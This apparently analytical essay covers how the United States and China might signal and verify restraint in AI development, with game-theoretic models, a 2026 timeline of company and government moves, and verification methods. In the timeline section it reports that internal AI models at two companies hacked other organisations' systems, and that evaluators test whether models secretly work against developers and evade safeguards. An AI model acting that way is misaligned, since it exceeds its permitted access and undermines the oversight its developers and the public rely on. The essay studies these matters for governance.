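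A series of gestures could add up in the same way. If a hostile initiator would make each one half the time, four in a row would raise trust from 0.30 to 0.46, 0.63, 0.77 and then 0.87. Osgood reasoned similarly about long runs of concessions. But the calculation assumes that a hostile government decides independently each time. If it is the kind of patient cheat that Nicholas Wheeler warned about, the rival learns almost nothing from the gestures after the first.

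AI acceleration makes such deception more attractive. Yoder points out that a state whose power is growing has good reason to behave well while others can still stop it, whatever it plans to do later. American analysts reasoned this way about China in the early 2000s. China was mostly cooperating with the American-led order, but a hostile China would have done the same to avoid provoking opposition while its economy grew. Washington could not tell whether China was hostile, so it hedged. Analysts in Beijing could now reason the same way about an American government that warned of a coming leap in its own capabilities and offered to show restraint.

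### Four ways to pay for a promise

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They worry that a government expecting such a threat might start a preventive war. They consider promises about how the United States would use dominance once it had it, and deliberately leave out promises to slow development or avoid dominance. Their findings therefore need some adjustment before they apply to an initiator's limits on its own research.

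The political scientist Kai Quek divides costly signals into four types. The two examples involving a foreign base come from research on threats.

| Type of cost | When the sender pays | Example | Main weakness as a promise of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public promise that would damage its reputation if broken | A dominant state may stop caring about its reputation |
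| Sunk | At once, whatever it does later | Building a base in an ally's territory | A hostile government will pay it too |
| Installment | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining that base | A hostile government will pay it too |
| Reducible | At once, but it recovers the cost by keeping its word | Keeping chips in a country that could seize them | The loss may look small beside the gains from dominance |

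Their least intuitive result is that a peaceful sender cannot distinguish itself through sunk costs, because a hostile sender would accept any cost that a peaceful one would. In their game, the rival watches the sender's signal and then decides whether to start a preventive war, which would cost each side c. If there is no war, the sender becomes dominant, and a hostile sender gains V from exploiting this. A peaceful sender would therefore accept a signal cost of up to c to avoid the war, while a hostile sender would accept up to c + V. If c is 10 and V is 50, these limits are 10 and 60.

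Kydd reaches a more hopeful result because his hostile player, if it cooperates, also gives up the chance to exploit its partner in the first round. Patell and Guest's hostile sender has nothing to exploit until it becomes dominant, so it loses nothing extra by waiting.

A limit on AI development combines features of both models. The progress that the initiator forgoes is a sunk cost, and a hostile government would accept that loss if it still expected to become dominant. But a long enough limit also shrinks the lead it would need to dominate, and a hostile government minds that more than a peaceful one does. Patell and Guest's game leaves out this effect because it assumes that the sender will become dominant whatever it does. A slowdown can also reassure a rival that never comes to trust the initiator, because the initiator will be less able to harm it.

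Tying hands works differently from the other costs. In Patell and Guest's basic game, it succeeds only if the penalty for breaking the promise is at least as large as V. A hostile government then keeps its promise to avoid the penalty, and the rival never learns whether the government is hostile. The penalty for breaking a public promise is unlikely to be that large. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the country gains by it, and other states would have little leverage over a country that no longer needed them. Yoder cites experiments in which voters punished broken assurances less than broken threats, or did not punish them at all. Patell and Guest cite a more encouraging survey experiment, which found that fear of losing an international reputation can make assurances credible.

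Reducible costs do not depend on anyone's disapproval. The most concrete proposal is for the United States to house a large number of AI chips in a country over which it has little control. It could keep using them remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. The chips could stay there indefinitely, so a hostile government could not simply wait to get them back, as it could with money that the host had to return on a set date. Patell and Guest acknowledge that a government with overwhelming power might recapture the chips, and that no politically acceptable deposit may be large enough to restrain it.

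Part of the difficulty is the "power-shift problem". A promise has to hold in a future in which the initiator is much stronger than it is today, and a penalty that looks enormous now may be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer. The "type-shift problem" is that the initiator's aims may change, either because a new government takes over or because the same leaders want different things once they have the power to get them. Any rival can see that American presidents serve for only four years at a time. In the model, the rival holds off from war only while the chance that a peaceful government turns hostile is no more than the loss it would suffer from war divided by the loss it would suffer under domination. If domination would be ten times as bad as war, a chance above one in ten is enough for the rival to start a war.

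These results assume that dominance is certain. A real rival would be unsure whether AI can give anyone that much power, whether the United States is on course to get it, and whether the United States would use it against them. If the rival gave each of these a probability of one half and treated them as independent, it would see a one-in-eight chance of being dominated. Modest reassurance might then lower the danger below the level at which war seemed worthwhile. Reassurance also need not be the only way to avert an attack. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the other ways Karl Mueller lists are protecting AI facilities and threatening to retaliate.

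A warning about AI acceleration complicates this more hopeful case, because the rival learns from it that the initiator is probably on course for greater power. If the rival raises its estimate of that probability from 50% to 90%, its estimated chance of being dominated rises from about 13% to 23%. To offset this, the initiator would have to nearly halve the rival's estimate of the chance that it would abuse its power. Restraint alone can have the same effect. Patell and Guest note that new rules for AI-derived weapons could lead other governments to suspect that such weapons were on the way.

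### How long cheating can go unseen

If the rival responds with a limit of its own, each side has to decide every month whether to keep to its limit or secretly break it. Game theorists model this choice as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. If both sides keep to their limits, each gets R, the reward for mutual restraint, every month. A side that cheats gets T, the temptation payoff, every month until the other side notices. The other side then abandons its own limit for good, and both get P, the payoff from an open race.

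A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare on firms that secretly fix prices explains that a delay in detection makes such deals harder to sustain, because the cheat profits for longer before anyone punishes it. If cheating goes unseen for k periods, restraint survives only if

δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much a side values the next period compared with this one. *Repeated Games*, a textbook chapter, treats it instead as the chance that the game continues for another round, which suits a race that might end suddenly. The condition comes from comparing two streams of payoffs. A side that cheats gets T for the first k periods and P afterwards, while a side that keeps to the limits gets R in every period. The first k periods carry 1 − δ^k of the total weight that a side gives to the present and future, and the later ones carry δ^k. Cheating is therefore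 worth (1 − δ^k)T + δ^k P on average, and a side gains nothing from it if this is no more than R.

If T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 0.5. With δ = 0.9, δ^k is 0.53 after six periods and 0.48 after seven, so restraint holds only if cheating is detected within six periods. If a period is a month, each government has to be confident of catching the other within half a year. The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme for far longer.

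The permitted lag changes sharply with the other numbers. R and P stay at 3 and 1 throughout this table.

| Temptation (T) | Discount factor (δ) | Longest lag that restraint survives |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9 | 6 periods |
| 5 | 0.8 | 3 periods |
| 9 | 0.9 | 2 periods |
| 4 | 0.9 | 10 periods |

AI acceleration makes matters worse by raising T, because each month of secret work speeds up the next, and by lowering δ, because fewer months may remain before one side is too far ahead to stop. Access to data centres and other ways of detecting violations sooner would reduce k. An agreement could also reduce T. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of chips that could enforce agreed limits, argues that an agreement is more stable if a state that breaks it cannot quickly build a large lead.

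The formula assumes that the other side can always punish a cheat later, so it is too generous if cheating can win the race outright. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader and a follower who each choose whether to pause or secretly advance until a public review. The other side can respond only if monitors catch the cheat before it breaks out. After a breakout the game is over, so even a cheat that cares about the future has no punishment to fear.

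*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues against racing to build superintelligence, suggests that the prisoner's dilemma may be the wrong game. If an unrestrained race is likely to end in disaster for both sides, neither would want to break an agreement unless it thought the other was already doing so. In the formula, T is then smaller than R, so the right-hand side is negative and restraint holds however long the lag. Even verification that is far from perfect could be enough to start cooperation.

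Much therefore depends on whether the rival believes the warning. A government that accepts the danger has less to gain from cheating and needs less monitoring to comply. One that thinks it can control its own AI will still see T as 5 or more, however many scientists tell it otherwise. Even if both governments fear the race, each needs some confidence that the other does too. In a single round of Kydd's game, benign players who each think the other is less than 50% likely to be benign would compete, although both would rather cooperate.

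### Whether knowing the score makes a race safer

From a warning, the rival also learns something about how far ahead the initiator is. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how such knowledge affects a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed level of skill and chooses how careful to be. Care slows a team down, the fastest team wins, and a careless winner may cause a disaster that harms everyone. The danger grows as the teams know more about their own and each other's skill, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a definite reason to be less careful.

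Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager reach a less gloomy answer in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They allow for races in which a small advantage improves a side's chances without guaranteeing victory. In such races, both sides can be more careful if disclosure shows that they are far apart, but they take more risks if it shows that they are close.

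Both models assume that being careful slows development and that competitors share the damage from an accident. They cover the warning, but neither includes an initiator that slows down to influence its rival. Narrowing a large lead is one of the few ways to convince a suspicious rival that the initiator will not exploit that lead, but the models suggest that both sides are most tempted to cut corners when the race is close.

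## Offers of restraint made so far by AI companies and governments

By early December 2026, no government appeared to have warned a rival about AI acceleration, limited its own side and invited the rival to do the same. American AI companies had taken some of these steps, mostly toward one another. The US and Chinese governments had agreed to talk about AI risks, but neither had offered to slow down. Each act can be assessed by whether the company or government announced it, gave something up, let outsiders check it, aimed it at a rival, and got anything comparable in return.

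### Anthropic's promise to stop alone

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied the development of stronger models to stronger safeguards. The policy's central commitment was never to train an AI system unless the company could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*. The commitment did not depend on what competitors did.

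Anthropic hoped that other companies would adopt rules similar to its own, and several soon did. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that month, sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, promised to publish similar frameworks. But copying a policy requires little sacrifice. Each company wrote its own thresholds and decided for itself whether a model had reached them. Outsiders could read the documents but could not easily tell whether they had slowed any company down.

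Anthropic withdrew its central commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if the company alone stopped training while competitors continued. Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to be open about risks and to match its rivals' safety efforts, which Nolan considers a much weaker constraint.

Kaplan's argument makes sense for a single company, but if every company promises only to match its rivals' restraint, none will move first and all can keep the promise while racing. The withdrawal also made Anthropic's later offers easier to doubt. The company called the change a pragmatic response to new political and competitive conditions and denied giving in to the market, but a sceptic could still conclude that its promises would last only as long as competition allowed.

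### The June warning

On 4 June Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, which presented the company's evidence of AI acceleration and its conditional offer to slow down. The terms for a pause were demanding. Several well-funded laboratories at or near the frontier, in more than one country, would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to settle what would trigger the pause, what would end it and who would judge disputes. Anthropic's own commitment was closer to a forecast than a promise. It wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if others verifiably did so.

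Anthropic acknowledged that it could pause alone immediately, but argued that this would not start the wider public deliberation it wanted. Osgood would have disputed that, and the Berg letter did lead to an international conference. Anthropic may still be right about AI, where competitors have far more money at stake than the biologists had. Nobody has tested the claim in AI by pausing and inviting others to join.

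The companies the offer was aimed at, OpenAI, xAI, Alphabet, Meta and the French company Mistral, had no immediate comment, Dawn reported. Observers paid more attention to Anthropic's finances. The company had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing the week before, at a valuation of $965 billion, and some suspected it of trying to stir up interest in its shares. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had earlier accused Anthropic of using safety to win regulations that would slow its rivals, which the company denies.

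*Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, notes the same coincidence between the appeal for a pause and the stock-market filing. It also describes Anthropic as warning that recursive self-improvement could arrive within two years, although the company's own timeline dated that stage only "20XX?". A government that warned China about AI acceleration would have to expect Chinese analysts to look for its commercial motives too, and perhaps to pass on a more alarming forecast than the government had made.

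### A letter and several pauses

By early September, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI development might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and asked the American government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter. The signatories correctly identified AI-run research as the problem but did not say how to pace it, and neither they nor their employers gave anything up by signing.

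OpenAI and Anthropic did pause training on new models that summer, but for a different reason. In July both disclosed that their internal models had hacked into other organisations' systems. They largely restarted training once they had strengthened their safeguards. OpenAI said in August that it had halted, for two weeks, the training that prepares its newest models for release. Anthropic said it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI paused the training of its latest models again in late September, according to the Associated Press, and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

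These pauses delayed the companies' research, which none of their policies or letters had clearly done. Like any short halt made for safety, they are better evidence of fear than of willingness to give up an advantage. Neither company invited anyone to join its pause, and outsiders had to rely largely on the companies' word for what had stopped and for how long.

OpenAI and Anthropic supported coordination in principle but did not invite competitors to match their restraint. They could have done so with little further sacrifice, for instance by offering to extend a pause they were already making if a competitor stopped too. Anthropic said the world would benefit if the industry adopted a "lawful, verifiable, effective" way of pacing development together, where "lawful" presumably refers to antitrust law. OpenAI's chief scientist wrote in favour of coordinating to slow future development as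 needed. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, notes that neither company adopted a formal pause for that purpose.

### Two pledges to admit evaluators

On 12 September Dario Amodei came closer to what Osgood recommended. His essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to its systems. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and called this access the key step in verifying any promise to slow down. Anthropic was "unilaterally committing to this step now" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same day that his company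 would do likewise.

Amodei announced a specific step, took it without waiting for his competitors and invited them to follow. The largest of them agreed within hours. The step did not slow anyone's research, but it addressed one of the main obstacles to a slowdown, which is that a company that promises to stop training needs someone others trust to confirm that it has stopped.

Anthropic began to carry out its pledge on 15 October. CNA reports in *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. The METR employees may publish their findings without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic can redact some material, such as customer data and certain details of how it builds its models. Anthropic says in *An update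 on independent evaluators* (2026) that it is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early talks with several other organisations.

Gyges had already argued in September that METR could not be a meaningful check because it had too few staff, its people had close social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic could take away any authority METR had. METR itself had disclosed the social ties. The objection about authority is the strongest, because banks, by comparison, cannot dismiss their supervisors. METR's November assessment supports both sides, since METR published its own estimate of Anthropic's speed-up but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind it.

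OpenAI did not announce its pilot programme with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce until 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes each organisation's role. Apollo is testing whether selected models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR is examining alignment and monitoring in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire is studying models while they train, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers, and Transluce is looking for gaps in the company's alignment tests.

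The assessors get access to some of what OpenAI's researchers use, including source code and training data, depending on what each evaluation needs. This is less than Altman had promised. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR, 2026) reports that many AI safety researchers said the programme fell far short of his pledge. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of organisations and hopes the pilot will lead to something that meets the pledge, but agrees that it does not do so itself.

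It is also unclear how far OpenAI was responding to Anthropic. The company linked the pilot to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from late September in which American AI companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz points out that the company did not mention Altman's pledge. OpenAI was also under legal pressure, as California sued it in the week of the announcement over what the state's attorney general described as some 80 incidents showing a loss of control.

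Anthropic has therefore largely done what it promised, subject to doubts about METR's independence, and OpenAI has done part of it. Joshua Goldstein described the same kind of partial reciprocation between great powers. A competitor that took Altman's promise in September as a full match would have overestimated it.

### Why Washington refuses to brake

On 8 September Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary who was leading American AI talks with China, rejected a pause. "We can't pause," he said. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He told the same audience that nothing else would matter if China pulled away in AI, as ChinaTechNews reported in *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026).

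President Trump took a similar position for different reasons. The day after Amodei's essay appeared, he played down calls to slow the industry and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". At the end of his summit with President Xi Jinping on 26 September, he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He put the American lead at a year or more and said that a country in the lead does not open up its technology to the other side, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

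Bessent's argument leaves more room for a reciprocal deal than Trump's, because it rests on a prediction about China that a Chinese pause would prove wrong. The Center for American Progress sees a possible opening there, but concedes that the administration might not change its mind even if China paused. If the aim is to stay ahead, as in Trump's argument, Chinese restraint would only widen the American lead, and matching it would give up the added advantage. This is close to the deadlock that George Downs and colleagues described.

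The administration has other reasons not to go first. Bessent said in November that keeping American laboratories ahead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit that month, Trump called AI the greatest technological transformation since the Industrial Revolution and said he did not want to destroy its potential. He accepted that it had some bad elements that needed careful handling, but opposed any global regulation that could restrain it, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. Someone who expects great benefits from AI and thinks an authoritarian rival would use a pause to catch up can reasonably refuse to go first.

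Yet the same government has held back American models. It used export controls to keep Anthropic's Mythos and Fable off the market for weeks, and it got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress describes a secret system that in effect licenses American frontier models but exempts Chinese models that anyone can download.

These limits cost American companies sales, and Chinese observers could see that the products were missing. But Washington imposed the limits for its own security, kept the rules secret and asked nothing of Beijing, so they did little to show China that the United States was willing to restrain itself. They also applied to the release of models, and a company that cannot sell a model can still use it to speed up its own research.

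### What Beijing has objected to

At the start of September the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV published two conditions for talks on AI, which many observers took to be the government's. The two countries would have to distinguish "a genuine security threat" from technological competition, and the United States would first have to prove that any rules worked equally well against its own companies. CCTV singled out Anthropic and asked why Washington should not investigate its own firms and have third parties audit them before asking China to restrict its models. It also raised the possibility of joint testing, and perhaps regulation, of capabilities that could do serious harm.

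The second condition requires the American side to move first. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has mostly met it already, because state attorneys general were investigating OpenAI and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. This assessment is generous, since those audits are more than a year away and the federal rules were still secret when the Center wrote it. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI might help meet the condition, but they are there with the companies' permission, and CCTV was asking what the government would do.

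Amodei's essay appeared less than two weeks after the CCTV post and made Beijing more suspicious. He wrote that pacing AI worldwide would require cooperation with China, and that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

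On 14 September, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, and that all parties should work together, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). In the quoted remarks, he rejected the attempt to hold China back but did not say whether China would slow down if the United States did. No official Chinese statement in the record accepts a slowdown.

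China has a reason for its position, since a slowdown that left the chip controls in place would hold it behind the United States while limiting its ability to catch up. Lizzi C. Lee, of the Asia Society Policy Institute, asked what cooperation on safety could look like if Washington also restricted China's access to computing power. A few days before the essay, American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to copy American models. China's commerce ministry called the charge groundless and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly.

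Chinese leaders talk about the danger of losing control of AI. Xi has called for it to remain "always under human control", and the head of the Ministry of State Security wants systems for managing AI risks to be built faster. The Center for American Progress suspects that the Communist Party fears a rogue AI that could threaten its rule, and that it worries more about an American laboratory rushing out a model than about its own companies. If so, Beijing would have a selfish reason to want American restraint but might feel much less need to offer any in return.

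### From the incident channel to Shenzhen

At the September summit in Washington, the US and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular discussion that the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). In its one-page account, the Chinese foreign ministry also described a mechanism for communicating about AI incidents.

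Analysts told VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, that the channel might be used to report an AI agent that had broken into foreign systems or an accidental cyberattack that had shut down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the modest results might be close to the most that U.S.-China relations would allow. He said China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

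Bessent sounded more cooperative on 10 November than he had in September. In New York, he said he wanted a relationship based on "balance and reciprocity". He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgement in command, and he said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings. He also warned against illusions about how far the two countries' interests differed. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports no offer in the speech to limit American development.

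Six days later the Trump administration announced new restrictions to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres outside China. The United States argued that Chinese firms were renting chips they could not legally buy, and could use them for military purposes. Amodei had asked for action on the same loophole in September, though this does not show that he influenced the decision. Beijing threatened countermeasures the day after the announcement. Chinese officials must have found it strange that the new rules came just before a meeting about shared risks.

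Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the APEC summit. In its account of the meeting, Beijing called for closer coordination on AI safety and for keeping AI under human control, but did not mention chips. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the two governments had by then agreed "in principle to explore" a way to notify each other about incidents, and its scope was still unclear. The agreement's wording is weaker than that of the September announcements.

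Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thought China's warmth toward Trump had a practical purpose. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, she says Beijing attributed the latest restrictions to divisions within the American administration and hoped Trump would prevent further ones. Beijing may therefore have stayed silent on chips to protect a useful relationship, so its silence is weak evidence of its view of AI acceleration.

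The most definite result concerned military AI. Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not launch major operations by itself. He said the agreement was unrelated to competition between the two countries, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

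The idea of keeping humans in charge of military AI extends an understanding from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither government has said whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole, a question raised in Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Nor has either explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Until they settle both points, no one can tell whether either government has given up something it wanted to do.

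Trump and Xi are due to meet again on 14 and 15 December at the G20 summit near Miami. AI regulation is reportedly on the agenda, along with trade and Taiwan. The German investors' guide *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026) reports that China has announced export controls on some types of robot from 29 December, and that restrictions on selected AI products may follow. The guide does not link these measures to the American chip rules.

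### What each side returned

| Act | What it cost its maker | What outsiders could check | Addressed to | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scaling policy, 2023 | A delay if safeguards fell behind | The text, but little of the compliance | Other AI companies | Similar frameworks; Anthropic dropped its main promise in 2026 |
| Conditional offer, June 2026 | Nothing yet | Nothing yet | Frontier developers everywhere | None that others could see |
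| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Nothing definite | The signatures | The American government | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it; Washington refused to slow down |
| Training pauses, summer 2026 | Weeks of some training | Mostly the companies' own statements | Nobody | None invited |
| Anthropic's evaluators, September 2026 | Some secrecy and control | METR's published findings | Other frontier companies | OpenAI promised the same and delivered part of it |
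| American limits on releasing models | Weeks of sales for the companies | Missing products, but not the rules | Nobody abroad | None invited |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Little so far | The announcement | Each government to the other | Joint agreement, with no published terms |
| Humans in military decisions, November 2026 | Unclear | Nothing yet | Each government to the other | Bessent claimed agreement; Beijing described it more vaguely |

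American companies have copied one another's rules and promises, sometimes very quickly. They were slower to carry them out, and none has slowed its research because a competitor did. The one offer to slow down together required everyone to move at once, and the pauses that took place came with no invitation to match them. Companies have therefore shown that they will match, at least in part, a step that reduces their privacy, but there is little evidence about whether they would slow down if a rival did.

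Neither the United States nor China has limited its own AI development and asked the other to follow, so neither has refused to match a pause by the other. Bessent's prediction that China would not stop may be right, but nothing that has happened since September settles the question.

The governments have been quickest to return pressure. Beijing threatened countermeasures within a day of the November chip rules, but the incident channel still had no published terms almost two months after the two leaders agreed to it. Russell Leng found the same imbalance in interstate crises. A threat is much quicker to prepare than a working channel, though, so comparing the two exaggerates the difference.

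Each side has so far described what the other should do first. Bessent would not pause because China would not, and CCTV wanted Washington to control American companies before asking China for anything. CCTV's condition is easier for an initiator to use, because the United States could meet more of it without a Chinese promise, for instance by publishing the rules it already applies to American models. CCTV did not say whether China would then restrain its own developers.

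## Limits on training and on AI-run research

An initiator would have to decide what to limit. It could halt its largest training runs, ration the computing its AI systems use for research, temporarily withhold new models from its own researchers, or stop adding data centres. All four would set the initiator back, but they differ in how much a rival could see and how far they would slow AI acceleration.

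### Five tests for a limit

1. **Can the rival see it?** The rival needs to observe the limit with its own instruments or through access that the initiator grants. It also needs to notice a breach quickly, because mutual restraint breaks down if cheating goes unseen for long.
2. **How fast can the initiator undo it?** If the rival does nothing, the initiator will want to resume with little lasting damage.
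3. **What does it cost?** A limit that costs nothing proves nothing. One that costs too much will never get past the initiator's own legislators and companies.
4. **Can the rival match it?** A country with fewer advanced chips and different companies needs a comparable step that it could take without accepting permanent inferiority.
5. **Does it slow AI acceleration?** A limit can pass the other four tests and leave AI systems doing just as much research as before.

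### What each limit would stop

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, is the most detailed proposal for halting large training runs. It measures a run by its compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24, so the ban would prohibit runs of a size that Chinese developers have already completed. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows what scale is dangerous, and because better algorithms get more capability from the same compute every year.

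An initiator acting alone would probably choose a higher threshold, so that only its largest training runs stopped. But if Chinese companies never trained above that threshold, Beijing could match the halt at once without slowing any of them down. A lower threshold would make a matching Chinese halt more meaningful, but would also stop much more American work.

A training halt is easy to lift, since the chips stay where they are and engineers can continue from a saved copy of a half-trained model. It would also limit AI acceleration less than it appears to. No stronger model would take over more of the research, but existing models could keep improving algorithms and running small experiments, and a company could give them the chips freed by the halt. Scher and colleagues recognize part of this problem and would also restrict research into better algorithms by law.

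A cap on the compute that AI agents use for AI research would directly target the source of the acceleration. These agents carry out long tasks by themselves, such as writing training code or running a series of experiments. If AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic, removing its contribution entirely would slow the pace from 2 to about 1.2 times the earlier rate. A partial cap would do less, and staff could get around it by asking an AI assistant for help one step at a time.

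A company could lift the cap in minutes by reallocating its chips, but defining the cap would take much longer. An agent that makes a model cheaper to run for customers may also make the next model cheaper to train, and somebody would have to decide whether the agent's work counted as AI research.

A delay before internal use would slow the cycle in which each model helps build its successor. A company would finish and test a new model, then wait perhaps two months before its researchers and agents could use it. According to Goldstein, new models now come out every four months on average. If nothing else drove progress, a two-month delay would lengthen the cycle from four months to six. The actual effect would be smaller because the previous model would keep contributing during the delay.

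The delay also gives the company time to look for dangerous behaviour before the model helps to build anything, and both countries can wait the same number of days however many chips they own. The leader would still give up more, because the model it keeps idle is better.

Under a standstill on new data-centre capacity, companies would not build new sites or switch on more chips at existing ones. AI-run research would continue on the chips already in place, so the standstill would have little effect at first but more over time. Goldstein estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown by more than 300% a year since 2022. After a six-month standstill, a company that had planned to quadruple its capacity every year would have half the capacity it had planned for that point.

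The standstill is the slowest of the four limits to undo. Builders take other jobs, suppliers sell the equipment to someone else, and a site may lose its place in the queue for a grid connection. The initiator could avoid some of this by finishing the buildings and leaving the new chips switched off, but the rival would then see it preparing for a sudden expansion, much as Soviet engineers prepared for the tests of 1961. A standstill would also be hard for China to match while American export controls remain.

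### What outsiders can learn, and how

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, including that developers would learn to train one large model across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, which would make watching only the biggest sites much less useful.

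Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into separate checks. The rival has to confirm that the initiator has described its declared computing accurately, that the known data centres are doing no undeclared computing, and that there are no hidden data centres. A cheat will choose whichever check is easiest to evade, so the system is only about as good as its weakest check.

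Satellites can photograph construction, cooling equipment, power lines and substations without anyone's permission, so they are the natural way to monitor a standstill. Baker and colleagues nevertheless treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods, because finding a data centre reveals little about how its owner uses it. Chips inside an ordinary warehouse may also escape notice.

**Power and heat readings** show how busy a site is. Nearly all the electricity that enters a data centre leaves as heat, so an infrared image of the cooling equipment gives a rough check on the power figures. Harack and colleagues say national grid records could also help, since a large unexplained load might be an undeclared data centre. Governments are reluctant to share such records because an enemy could use them to plan an attack.

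**Chip records** show how many chips a country has and who is supposed to own them. A registry would give each chip an identity that inspectors could check later. One low-tech suggestion is to stick glitter to the chip and photograph the random pattern, which is very hard to copy. A chip could also reply to a coded signal, and the response time would limit how far away it could be, because no signal travels faster than light. These methods don't reveal what a chip computes, and the registry would not include smuggled chips.

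**On-site inspectors** can count chips, trace cables and confirm that a machine is off. American and Soviet inspectors did comparable work under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Harack and colleagues think data centres should be easier to open to inspectors than missile plants, because a visitor cannot see a model or an algorithm by walking past the racks. Khrushchev's other worry would remain, because counting the chips could reveal that a country was weaker than it claimed.

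The main difficulty is the number of chips. Nvidia alone shipped about 3.76 million data-centre processors in 2023, so inspectors could not keep examining all of them. Harack and colleagues propose that inspectors check a site thoroughly once, then return for repairs, to check random samples, and when the other side demands a visit. Scher and colleagues propose giving inspectors continuous access at first, and forbidding anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

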